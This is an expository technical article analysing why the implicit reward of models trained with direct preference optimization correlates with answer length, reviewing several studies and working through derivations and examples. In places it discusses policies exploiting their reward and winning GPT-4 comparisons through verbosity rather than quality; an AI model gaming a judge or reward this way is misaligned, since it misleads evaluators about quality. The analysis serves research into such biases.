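# Length correlation in direct preference optimization: when drift and policy collapse produce it, and why

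## What DPO trains, and three things called length bias

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on human judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to score answers and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO skips the scoring model. It spread quickly, and by the time Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) wrote *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, nine of the top ten models on Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models had been trained partly with DPO.

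Models trained with DPO tend to write long answers, and the extra length often doesn't make the answers better. Every DPO-trained model also implicitly assigns a score to any answer. Park and colleagues found that this score correlated only weakly with length on the training answers, but strongly on answers the model wrote itself. Understanding this result requires knowing what the score is and what people mean by "length bias", a term with at least three meanings.

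### From preference pairs to a loss

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token given the ones before it. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, π, and treat it as a probability distribution over whole answers y to a prompt x. Each example in the preference data contains a prompt, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (w for winning, l for losing).

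To get from choices to numbers, RLHF and DPO both usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has an unseen reward r(x, y), and the probability that a person picks y₁ over y₂ is

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 2 raises the higher-reward response's chance to about 88%. The chance depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it.

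RLHF fits a reward model to the data under this assumption and then trains the policy to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with the answers y sampled from π.

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over answers sampled from the policy, and it is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, and a run's KL budget is the amount of divergence allowed. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the answers in its training data, and without a penalty the policy might lose its variety and settle on a single high-reward answer.

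This objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and scales up those of high-reward answers. Z(x) is whatever number makes the result add to one. It is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it very expensive even to estimate, and for RLHF the formula is therefore not much use. DPO reads it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

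r(x, y) = β log[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the troublesome term cancels. Put the trainable policy in place of the optimal one, look for the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely, and the result is the DPO loss, averaged over all pairs:

L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

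This is ordinary classification. Training normally starts with π equal to π_ref, so both log ratios are zero and the loss is log 2. Each gradient step pushes up the log-probability of the preferred answer and pushes down that of the rejected one, with a weight that starts at one half and shrinks as the margin for that pair grows. (The weight matters: a naive version without it could make the model degenerate.)

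The loss depends only on the margin, so it can decrease even when both log ratios fall, provided the rejected answer's falls further. β controls departure from the reference model indirectly, by setting how far apart the log ratios must be to reach a given margin. For a margin of 2, they must differ by 4 when β is 0.5 and by 40 when β is 0.05, so a smaller β permits more departure. No term in the loss measures the KL divergence of the policy's actual output from the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) write in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during optimization.

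### The implicit reward

The quantity inside the loss,

r̂(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

is the implicit reward. Anyone with the two models can compute it for any answer, including answers that appear in no dataset. It leaves out β log Z(x), which does no harm when comparing two answers to one prompt. Across prompts it is less innocent, because the preference data determine a reward only up to an arbitrary function of the prompt. Studies of length correlation pool answers to many prompts in one regression, and the loss never makes that kind of comparison.

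The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the implicit reward is a sum too:

r̂(x, y) = Σₜ β log[π(yₜ | x, y₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎)].

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived the same expression by treating each token as a separate decision with its own reward. In their version of the loss, the preferred answer contributes N terms and the rejected answer contributes M terms, and N and M can differ.

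Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy gives each token of an answer a slightly higher probability than the reference model does, with an average log ratio of 0.02. A 100-token answer then has an implicit reward of 0.2, and a 200-token answer has 0.4. But log ratios can also be negative. If they average zero, a long answer has no advantage in expectation, and if they average below zero, it has a disadvantage. Some developers rule out a length correlation by definition. For example, the technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) replaces the sum with a mean per token, on the grounds that a summed margin partly reflects length.

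*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the log ratio of a single answer a "KL divergence". The KL divergence is an average of such log ratios and cannot be negative, whereas a single log ratio can. The implicit reward is β times the log ratio, so its average over the policy's own answers is β KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is never negative. Its average over the reference model's answers is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive.

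### Three quantities under one name

The length gap is how much longer the preferred answers in a dataset are than the rejected ones, so measuring it requires no model. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, Park and colleagues found that preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit TL;DR summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. These gaps of about 5% and 8% are small compared with the standard deviations of the lengths, which are about 74 and 14 tokens respectively.

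Growth is how much longer the policy's answers are than the reference model's, or than those in the data. On these two datasets, the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. A policy that only copied the lengths of the preferred answers would show far less growth.

The third quantity, length correlation, is how closely the implicit reward follows length on a chosen set of answers.

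Papers shift between these three meanings. Raheja and Pochhi, for example, present a single proposition on "length bias" that begins with annotators' preference for long answers and ends with a gradient that encourages the policy to be verbose. Lu and colleagues are more careful and separate bias in the labels from the algorithm's reliance on length. But they are distinguishing two causes of length growth, which leaves open whether growth and correlation occur together.

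They don't have to, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the reference model writes 40 tokens on average. There are two training pairs and two different trained policies, A and B, which give the training answers the same implicit rewards.

| Answers | Lengths in tokens | Implicit rewards | Mean length | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pair 1 (preferred, rejected) and pair 2 (preferred, rejected) | 30, 20 and 60, 50 | 2, −1 and 1, −2 | 40 | 0 |
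| Four answers written by policy A | 20, 30, 50, 60 | 2, 4, 4, 6 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Four answers written by policy B | 40, 60, 100, 120 | 5, 2, 6, 3 | 80 | 0 |

The two answers in each training pair differ in length by 10 tokens. The implicit reward ranks both pairs correctly but is uncorrelated with length across the four training answers. Policy A's answers are no longer than the reference model's, but the reward correlates strongly with length across them. Policy B's answers have doubled in length, but the reward is uncorrelated with length on every set of answers.

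Length growth and bias in the implicit reward can also diverge in real runs. *BA-DPO* (2026) measured the two separately in models trained on MultiPref, a set of human preference labels. Its bias measure is a gap in prediction, not a regression. It compares how well the implicit reward predicts annotators' choices on held-out pairs that differ in length with how well it does on pairs that do not, and the target is zero. Plain DPO made answers 96 tokens longer than the reference model's at 0.5 billion parameters and 68 tokens longer at 8 billion, with gaps of 0.13 and 0.09. R-DPO, which adds a term for the length difference inside the loss, removed 77 to 89% of the added tokens, but its gap was −0.04 at both sizes, which *BA-DPO* interprets as a reward that now favours the shorter answer. Token counts alone would have made this look like the better correction. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026)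 points to the opposite failure, in runs where a length penalty shortened the answers but a sizeable length correlation remained on the policy's own samples.

### R², slope and the choice of answers

The usual diagnostic is a linear regression, which fits a straight line to the implicit reward of each answer plotted against its length. The slope is the change in reward per extra token. R² is the share of the variance in reward that the line accounts for, from 0 (length doesn't help predict the reward) to 1 (the points lie exactly on a line). For policy A, the slope is 0.08 and R² is 0.8.

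Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the slope by ten but leaves R² unchanged, so R² is the same whether one regresses the implicit reward or the log ratio without β. R² also has no sign, so it alone would not have shown that the correlation on dataset answers turned negative when Park and colleagues used a strong length penalty.

R² also depends on how much the lengths vary. Suppose the slope is 0.05 per token and the residual scatter in the reward has a standard deviation of 2. If lengths have a standard deviation of 14 tokens, about that of the TL;DR data, R² is 0.11. If they have a standard deviation of 50, R² is 0.61. A higher R² on the policy's own answers could therefore mean that the reward has become more sensitive to length there, or only that the lengths vary more. Distinguishing the two requires the slopes and the spreads.

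R² also depends on the form of the regression. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) fits the log ratio on answers sampled from each model for held-out prompts. Its equation has no intercept, so the line must pass through the origin. Statisticians often compute R² for such fits relative to zero instead of the mean. Policy B in the table would then score 0.75 instead of 0, only because its rewards and lengths are both positive. The printed formula does not show which convention the plotted values use, so it is safer to compare those values with one another than with R² figures from other papers.

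The claim that "the implicit reward is correlated with length" is incomplete without saying which answers were used to measure the correlation. It can be measured on dataset answers, which were used to compute the loss, or on the policy's own samples, which are the kind of text users will see.

### Drift, collapse and the puzzle

Out-of-distribution drift occurs when the policy's answers move away from the kind found in the preference data. In policy collapse, probability shifts from the answers in the data to a narrow set of poor outputs, as when a summarizer returns the same broken phrase for every post. A policy can drift without collapsing. For example, a summarizer whose training summaries ran to 38 tokens may now write varied, accurate summaries of 75. Some drift is useful, since win rates in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues rose with KL divergence before they fell.

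"Collapse" has other meanings in this literature. Raheja and Pochhi use "preference collapse" for a policy that puts all its probability on the single answer with the highest reward, though that might be a good answer. They also attribute mode collapse to overly strong KL penalties in their introduction but to weak regularization in a later table, so it is worth checking which kind of collapse an author means before borrowing the explanation.

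In RLHF, drift and a faulty reward reinforce each other through a well-understood feedback loop. The policy writes new answers throughout training, and the reward model scores them. Some of those answers are unlike anything in the reward model's training data, and it scores some poor ones too highly. The next update then makes those poor answers more likely. If the reward model has learned to favor longer answers, this loop amplifies that bias.

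Offline DPO has no such loop. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method as learning from a static, pre-collected set of pairs. Online variants generate new answers during training and have them judged, but in offline DPO the policy generates no answers during training, so no reward, implicit or otherwise, scores a new answer and no update reinforces one. Yet the length correlation appears on new answers.

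Park and colleagues answer that the DPO policy is the optimal solution for its own implicit reward, so any exploitation in the policy must come from that reward. This is true of every policy, because substituting r̂ into the closed-form solution above returns π whether π is well trained, badly trained or random. The identity guarantees that a fault in the policy's probabilities is also a fault in the implicit reward, but we can't use it to explain how the fault arose. An explanation has to show how a loss computed only on dataset answers changed the probabilities of answers outside the dataset, and why those changes depended on length.

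## Pythia 2.8B: weak correlation on the training pairs, strong correlation on the model's own answers

The original evidence comes from one small model and two datasets. Park and colleagues started from Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and trained it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) to get the reference model. They then ran DPO on pairs from either Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) or the Reddit TL;DR summaries, with β at 0.5, 0.1 or 0.05. A run normally made one pass through the pairs (one epoch). For TL;DR that meant about 92,000 pairs in batches of 128, or roughly 720 updates.

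They sampled each policy's answers to 256 held-out prompts at temperature 1, which draws each token with the probability the policy gives it. They cut answers off at 512 tokens.

### How much longer the answers became

Preferred answers in the training pairs are only a few tokens longer than rejected ones, by either mean or median (57 against 51 tokens for HH and 36 against 34 for TL;DR). Yet the DPO policies' answers were roughly twice as long as those in the data, and they got longer as β got smaller.

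Park and colleagues followed a two-epoch run on HH with β at 0.1. Within the first tenth of an epoch, the policy's answers were almost twice as long as those of the fine-tuned starting model. Its win rate against the dataset's preferred answers, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about the same point, while length and KL divergence kept rising.

They hypothesize that the policy quickly learns to write longer answers under DPO, wins comparisons because GPT-4 is known to favour long answers, and never learns the harder aspects of quality. The timing fits this hypothesis, but it would also fit a more ordinary explanation in which the policy learned most of what it could from the pairs early on. A judge that rewards length is poorly suited to telling the two apart. A parallel run with a length penalty improved steadily throughout, which somewhat supports their hypothesis.

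One of their sample dialogues shows what the extra tokens can contain. After the assistant recommends a U-Haul for moving couches and beds, the user asks whether anyone can drive one. The fine-tuned model answered "No." The DPO policy wrote about 120 words, suggesting renting from a gas station and ending with the environmental benefits of less plastic packaging. Park and colleagues picked their examples to show plain DPO losing, so this answer is probably worse than average.

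Not every DPO run doubles answer length. When Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, its average answer length on a standard set of test questions rose from 252 to 276, an increase of less than 10%. UltraFeedback consists of answers written by language models and ranked by GPT.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports growth on three more datasets with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The paper is about RLHF, and its DPO results are in an appendix. This may be the earlier of the two reports, although the appendix could have been added in a later revision. The second column below gives the share of pairs in which the preferred answer is longer.

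| Dataset | Preferred answer longer | Tokens before DPO | Tokens after DPO | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD (synthetic dialogue preferences) | 63.1% | 59 | 68 | 15% |
| Stack (technical questions, ranked by upvotes) | 59.6% | 203 | 248 | 22% |
| WebGPT (long answers, human labels) | 55.7% | 100 | 164 | 64% |

The greater the length bias in a dataset's pairs, the less the policy's answers grew. If a policy simply copied and amplified that bias, RLCD should have produced the most growth, but it produced the least. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, and a cap of 256 tokens left the Stack answers little room to grow. Still, the table doesn't support the idea that the growth can be predicted from the training data.

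PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, lengthened answers more than DPO on all three datasets, to 94, 257 and 230 tokens. One would expect this if the feedback loop in RLHF adds to length growth that also occurs without it.

### Length and distance from the reference model

A smaller β allows more departure from the reference model and also gave longer answers, but a policy can evidently move far from the reference model without writing long answers. Park and colleagues plotted each run's KL divergence against its average answer length and found only a weak relation. Policies with a low β and a length penalty wrote answers about as short as those of plain DPO with β at 0.5, while their KL divergence was significantly higher.

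The implications for plain DPO are less clear, because only the penalized runs break the link. Each dataset has three runs without a penalty. Their answers get longer as β falls, and three points are too few to separate length from distance.

Length can be weakly related to KL divergence across runs and still correlate strongly with the implicit reward within a run, even though KL divergence and the implicit reward are built from the same log ratios. The KL plot compares whole runs, while the relation between length and reward can be steep around each run's own average. Suppose two runs both produce answers that average 80 tokens, but one has a KL divergence of 5 and the other 20. In each run, an answer's log ratio rises by 0.1 for every token above the average. Length then helps predict an answer's log ratio within either run, but it does not help predict which run has moved further.

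### The same reward on two sets of answers

The central test therefore regresses the implicit reward of each individual answer on the answer's length, using one trained policy.

Park and colleagues did this for the preferred and rejected answers in the dataset, and again for answers that the policy had written. They changed only the answers, keeping the formula and both models' weights the same. On the dataset answers they found "weak to no length correlation". On the policy's own answers, length explained 30 to 46% of the variance in reward, which is a correlation of 0.55 to 0.68.

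The R² range covers several runs with β at 0.1, including runs with a length penalty, and the text gives no separate figure for plain DPO. It also gives no R² for the dataset answers, so the only evidence of a weak correlation there is scatter plots and a verbal description. Plots for β at 0.05 and 0.5 show a similar pattern on both datasets.

Sampling error is a smaller concern. With 256 answers, and assuming reward and length are roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval is about 21 to 39% for an R² of 30% and about 37 to 55% for an R² of 46%. Neither result is plausible if the true value is zero, though chance might explain much of the difference between the two values.

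A more serious worry is that R² is higher on the policy's answers only because their lengths vary more. This can be checked roughly. Suppose the slope and the scatter around the line are the same for both sets, and the policy's lengths have k times the standard deviation of the dataset's. If R² is the value on the policy's answers, the dataset answers should show

R²_data = q / (q + k²), where q = R² / (1 − R²).

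If the R² on the policy's answers is 40%, q is about 0.67. In TL;DR, the dataset lengths have a standard deviation of about 14 tokens. If the standard deviation of the policy's lengths were 42 tokens, k would be 3 and the dataset R² would be 7%, which could easily look like no correlation on a scatter plot. So for TL;DR, the contrast might be largely due to the difference in the spread of lengths.

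A difference in length spread is less able to explain the HH result, because the dataset lengths already have a standard deviation of about 74 tokens. If the policy's lengths had a standard deviation of 110, the dataset R² should still be 23%, which would be a visible correlation. Lowering it to 7% would require a standard deviation of about 220 tokens. With a mean near 155 and a cap of 512, that is only possible if nearly every answer is either close to empty or close to the cap. The calculation assumes equal scatter, and a few very long dialogues may inflate the figure of 74. Still, it suggests that on HH the reward really does relate to length differently on the policy's own answers.

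The policy's answers are also longer than the dataset answers and respond to held-out prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the answers. Scoring the reference model's answers to the same 256 prompts would have helped, because that model hasn't drifted. Comparing dataset answers with policy answers of the same length would also have helped.

Another limitation is that the regression uses one answer for each of 256 prompts, so it never compares two answers to the same prompt. Some prompts call for longer answers than others. If the policy moved furthest from the reference model on those prompts, length would predict reward across the whole set, even if longer answers to the same prompt got no higher reward than shorter ones.

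### Sixteen answers to the same prompt

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected the kind of data that closes this gap, although their aim was to use the implicit reward to label answers without new annotation. Their method, DICE, starts from a model already trained with DPO and samples 16 answers to each prompt. It scores them with the model's own implicit reward, takes the highest-scoring answer as the winner and the lowest-scoring as the loser, and runs another round of DPO on these new pairs. They applied it to Zephyr 7B and a Llama 3 8B model, both already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback.

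The winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers, or roughly 170 to 200 English words, though this figure appears to be for Zephyr. Each winner and loser answer the same prompt, so differences between prompts can't cause this gap.

It is a difference in length and not a correlation, and picking the two extremes out of 16 makes it look larger than a comparison of two random answers would. If the rewards are roughly normal and average length rises linearly with reward, the expected gap is

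3.53 · ρ · s,

where ρ is the correlation between reward and length for a single prompt, s is the standard deviation of the 16 lengths, and 3.53 is the expected distance between the highest and lowest of 16 normal draws, in standard deviations. A gap of 1,031 characters then means that ρ times s is about 292. For ρ to match the correlations in Pythia, s would have to lie between about 430 and 530 characters, which seems plausible for answers that run to a couple of thousand characters. If s were 1,000, ρ would be only 0.29 and length would explain 9% of the variance. So the bias within prompts looks real, but its strength could be anywhere from modest to about what Park and colleagues found. For comparison, Singhal and colleagues computed the same kind of within-prompt correlation for separately trained reward models, using eight answers per prompt, and got averages of 0.55 to 0.72.

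Chen and colleagues also ran a useful control, though they didn't present it as one. They prompted the starting model to judge sampled answers on a scale from 0 to 5 and built pairs from those grades. They searched for the length penalty that would best even out the lengths of winners and losers, and it was zero for the judge's grades but not for the implicit reward. This makes it unlikely that long answers were simply better and any sensible scorer would have picked them. The control is imperfect because a six-point scale produces many ties, which dilute any length preference the judge has.

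Chen and colleagues think that length bias in preference tuning probably originates with human annotators who favour verbose answers. Their own data fit this explanation poorly, because GPT supplied the rankings in UltraFeedback, and they describe the length differences between the preferred and rejected answers as almost unbiased. Their models therefore resemble Pythia on HH and TL;DR in having little length gap in the pairs and a marked length bias on the models' own answers. A full replication would also need the implicit reward's correlation with length on the UltraFeedback answers themselves, which is missing.

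Using these scores as training labels gives DPO the feedback loop that the offline version lacks. After one more round on the uncorrected pairs, Zephyr's answers averaged 2,570 characters. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers with those of a fixed opponent, its win rate rose from 10.7 to 15.4%. Most of that apparent improvement came from length, since the length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if both sides' answers were equally long, rose only from 12.7 to 13.3%. Chen and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a length penalty from the reward before choosing winners.

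The implicit reward contains information besides length. On 500 pairs of answers from the Zephyr experiment, it agreed with GPT-4o's choice 69.8% of the time. A conventional reward model with the same starting model and training data agreed 62.4% of the time, and a reward model trained on 555,000 preferences agreed 65.6% of the time. This suggests that a reward biased towards length can still rank answers fairly well compared with other reward models, although the comparison relies on GPT-4o's choices, which may also be biased towards length.

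### Length gaps in newer preference data

The weak correlation on the training pairs depends on the pairs as well as on DPO, and newer datasets differ a lot in this respect. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) examine a cheap way to make preference data without a judge. Two models from the same family answer every prompt, and the larger model's answer counts as preferred and the smaller model's as rejected. The researchers started from a preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, an open model. That dataset drew its answers from many models and used a language model as judge. They kept its prompts and regenerated the answers with several pairs of models from the same family.

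| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Preferred answer longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset (many models) | Original dataset (many models) | 55.3% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 0.6B | 81.7% | 510 |
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 81.5% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B | 47.7% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 1B | 43.8% | −8 |

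The judged dataset, at 55%, is close to WebGPT and a little below Stack and RLCD. The Qwen3 and Gemma 2 pairs lean much more strongly towards longer answers, while the OLMo 2 pairs lean slightly towards shorter ones. The prompts are the same throughout, so the differences come from which models wrote the answers and how the preferred answer was chosen.

With the Qwen3 pairs, a link between reward and length on the training data is close to unavoidable. Suppose that after DPO the implicit reward ranks 90% of the pairs correctly, and that its mistakes are unrelated to length. The longer answer then receives the higher reward in 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 76%, of the Qwen3 pairs. The same calculation gives about 48% for the OLMo 2 7B and 1B pairs. A regression that pools all prompts might still show a small R² for Qwen3 if lengths vary much more from prompt to prompt than between the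 two answers in a pair. But the reward would still have a length bias on its training data, and explaining that bias would not require drift.

The pattern in Pythia may therefore not hold for every DPO model trained today. It might hold for models trained on judged data with a small length gap, although *BA-DPO* found some length bias in plain DPO's implicit reward even on held-out human-labelled pairs.

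The training runs of Curci and colleagues don't settle the matter, because they use a version of the loss that divides each log ratio by the length of the answer, and they don't regress the reward on length. But Curci and colleagues do show that removing the length gap leaves other shortcuts. They trained a simple classifier to tell preferred from rejected answers to school maths problems using only formatting, such as bold text, bullet points and the markers around the final answer. They tested it on two sets of pairs, one of them an OLMo 2 set with hardly any length gap. For a randomly chosen preferred answer and a randomly chosen rejected one, the classifier would score the preferred one higher 83% of the time in one set and essentially always in the other. Shortcuts like these could produce a length correlation even if the training pairs were perfectly balanced in length. If a policy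 learns to favour bullet points, and its longer answers contain more of them, the implicit reward will correlate with length on those answers.

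## How a sum over tokens can create the correlation

Formatting shortcuts could link reward to length even when the training pairs have no length gap, but the link can also arise without them because the implicit reward is a sum with one term per token. On the policy's own answers, those terms are positive on average, so longer answers tend to have higher totals.

### Opposite signs on the two sets of answers

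In a simple example, two models choose between tokens A and B at every step. The reference model picks each with probability 0.5. The policy picks A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The log ratio is then log(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 for every A and log(0.4/0.5) = −0.223 for every B.

In text written by the policy, token A appears 60% of the time, so the average log ratio is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or about +0.02 per token. In text written by the reference model, A appears half the time and the average is about −0.02. A 200-token answer therefore has an expected log ratio of about 4 if the policy wrote it and about −4 if the reference model did. The signs would be the same if the policy had moved towards B instead.

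This holds for real vocabularies too. Given the text so far, the expected log ratio of the policy's next token is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, which is never negative. Adding up over an answer gives

E[log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = E[KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KL_T], with y sampled from π,

where KLₜ is the divergence at token t and T is the length of the answer. On average, the running total can only rise as the policy writes. On the reference model's answers each step subtracts a divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), and the total can only fall. (The rule for the policy's answers assumes sampling at temperature 1.)

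Neither model generates the answers in a preference dataset, but the preferred ones usually resemble the reference model's because developers often make that model by fine-tuning on them. In their study of over-optimization, Rafailov and colleagues therefore approximate the average log ratio of preferred answers by −KL(π_ref ‖ π). They were addressing a common worry that the implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected answers fall during DPO training. Under this approximation, the implicit reward of preferred answers falls on average whenever a policy moves away from its reference model. This fall needn't hurt performance. As it grew on held-out preferred answers, win rates rose at first and declined only later.

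Their equation concerns the average over all answers and doesn't include length. The link to length comes from counting tokens, and it is only a tendency.

### A worked example

The calculation below is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the papers discussed here. It leaves out β, which doesn't affect R².

Suppose that on the policy's own answers each token's log ratio has variance ε² and mean ε²/2. The two are tied together because, for two similar distributions, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the log ratio. (In the two-token example the variance is 0.039 and the mean 0.020.) Suppose also that lengths have mean μ and standard deviation s, and are unrelated to the log ratios of individual tokens. An answer of n tokens then has an expected log ratio of nε²/2, with random scatter of variance nε² around it. Across many answers, length accounts for a variance of (ε²/2)²s²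 and the scatter for με², so

R² = x / (1 + x), where x = ε²s² / (4μ).

With a mean length of 100 tokens and a standard deviation of 40, x is 4ε². The table gives the KL divergence of a whole answer in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| ε | KL divergence (nats) | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 14% |
| 0.33 | 5.4 | 30% |
| 0.46 | 10.6 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 50% |

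The R² of 30 to 46% on Pythia's own answers could therefore arise at a divergence of roughly 5 to 11 nats in a policy with no learned preference for length. Even without preference training, adding random noise to the reference model's weights should produce a similar correlation if it caused the same divergence.

The same formula, written in terms of the whole-answer KL divergence D, is x = D s²/(2μ²), so R² depends only on D and on how widely lengths vary relative to their mean. If the policy's HH answers have a mean of 155 tokens and a standard deviation of 110, a divergence of 1.7 to 3.4 nats is enough. R² should also rise with D when the relative spread of lengths stays the same, which can be checked by comparing runs with different values of β.

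The example assumes that the next-token distributions stay fairly close, since the link between mean and variance breaks down otherwise. It also assumes that every prompt and every position drifts by the same amount. If some prompts drift further than others for reasons unrelated to length, the added scatter lowers R², but if prompts with long answers drift most, R² goes up.

The assumption that length is unrelated to the log ratios matters most, because it means that the policy's answers have the same length distribution as the reference model's. The example therefore produces a correlation without any growth in length, so something else must explain why Pythia's answers doubled in length.

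### Adding a change in length

Leaving out growth also makes the dataset answers harder to explain. If they behave like samples from the reference model, the same formula applies to them, but the line falls with length instead of rising. HH's preferred answers have a mean length of about 80 tokens and a standard deviation of 74. With the ε that gives an R² of 30 to 46% on the policy's HH answers (using the mean of 155 and standard deviation of 110 assumed above), the dataset answers should show a negative correlation with an R² of 27 to 43%, but Park and colleagues reported little or no correlation there. On TL;DR, dataset lengths vary much less. If the policy's summaries had a mean of 75 tokens and a standard deviation of 42, the predicted R² for the dataset answers would be about 9 to 16%, which would be easier to miss on a scatter plot.

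Allowing the policy's lengths to change may repair this. Let P_π(n) be the probability that the policy's answer to a given prompt is exactly n tokens long, and P_ref(n) the same for the reference model. For an answer y of n tokens,

log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] = log[P_π(n)/P_ref(n)] + log[π(y|n)/π_ref(y|n)].

The identity splits the log ratio exactly into a length part, which depends only on n, and a content part, which compares the two models' probabilities for this answer given that it has n tokens.

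The length part is the same function of n regardless of who wrote the answer, and it generally rises with n if the policy has shifted towards long answers. The content part averages to a KL divergence on the policy's own answers and to minus a KL divergence on the reference model's. The two parts therefore tend to rise together on the policy's answers. On answers like the reference model's, the length part tends to rise while the content part falls, so they may roughly cancel. A policy that has drifted and become wordier could therefore show the pattern found in Pythia, with a strong correlation on its own answers and a weak one on the dataset's. This is a conjecture. Sampling both models many times on the same prompts would give their length distributions and allow a direct test.

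Longer answers don't require much divergence. Suppose the reference model ends its answer at each token with probability 1/40, the policy does so with probability 1/80, and they are otherwise identical. The average length doubles from 40 to 80 tokens, but the KL divergence is only 0.31 nats. Each extra token adds 0.013 to the log ratio, so the reward is linear in length on every set of answers, including the reference model's own. The average reward over the reference model's answers is still negative, as it must be, despite the positive slope.

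A policy's responses can therefore become much longer with little drift from the reference policy, or stay short despite a lot of drift. This fits the weak relation between KL divergence and average length across Park and colleagues' runs.

### When the policy changes mostly at the start

The worked example spreads drift evenly over the answer, but in at least one model trained with a form of DPO, the drift is concentrated near the beginning. In *Shallow Preference Signals* (GEM workshop, 2025), Qi, Qiu and colleagues compared a Llama 3 8B model with the fine-tuned checkpoint it started from. Using 1,000 instructions, they estimated the KL divergence at each position by sampling 1,000 next tokens from the trained model. The divergence was high over the early tokens and shrank considerably as the answer went on.

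This weakens the growth of the log ratio with length. The correlation depends on how fast the running total rises around the lengths where answers end. If the divergence per token there is half the average for the whole answer, length accounts for only a quarter as much variance. In the example with 100-token answers and a total divergence of 10 nats, R² drops from 44% to 17%, and an R² of 30% requires a total divergence of about 21 nats instead of 5. If the divergence between the two models fell to zero after token 30, the content part would create no correlation among longer answers. Any remaining correlation would have to come from a change in the length distribution, or from prompts that differ in both drift and length.

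Qi and colleagues have supporting evidence from training. They cut both answers in every pair to a fraction of their length and ran DPO on the shortened pairs, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Share of each answer kept | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| No DPO training | 21.45% |
| 100% | 24.90% |
| 50% | 25.19% |
| 40% | 24.85% |
| 33% | 23.51% |
| 25% | 21.13% |

The first half of each answer was enough for the whole improvement, while the first quarter gave none. So the useful signal is towards the front, but not just in the first few words. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the data, because they think the difference between a good and a bad answer often appears early. But they concede that DPO itself may be poor at learning from later tokens. In either case, there would be less drift late in the answer.

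It is unclear how far this carries over to Pythia. The model in the position-by-position comparison is larger and more recent than Pythia, and it was trained with iterative DPO, which uses several rounds of training on newly collected answers. Repeating the measurement on Pythia would show how much of its correlation a sum over tokens can create.

### Unequal token counts inside the loss

So far the sum has mattered only after training, in computing the reward of a finished answer. Lu and colleagues examine it inside the loss, where the margin Δ subtracts a sum of T_l terms for the rejected answer from a sum of T_w terms for the preferred one. They argue that DPO overestimates the reward when the preferred answer is longer and underestimates it when the preferred answer is shorter. In their account, overestimated pairs then contribute more to the updates, and the policy becomes verbose. Unlike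 the worked example, this argument is meant to explain why answers get longer.

The argument has two gaps. First, extra terms increase a sum only if they are positive on average, and under the approximation of Rafailov and colleagues, the log ratios of preferred answers tend to be negative. A longer preferred answer could therefore just as well start with a lower sum. Second, the gradient multiplies each pair by σ(−Δ), which shrinks as the margin grows, so a pair with an inflated margin contributes less to the update. A longer answer still adds more token-level terms to the gradient, so it may have more influence on the model's weights.

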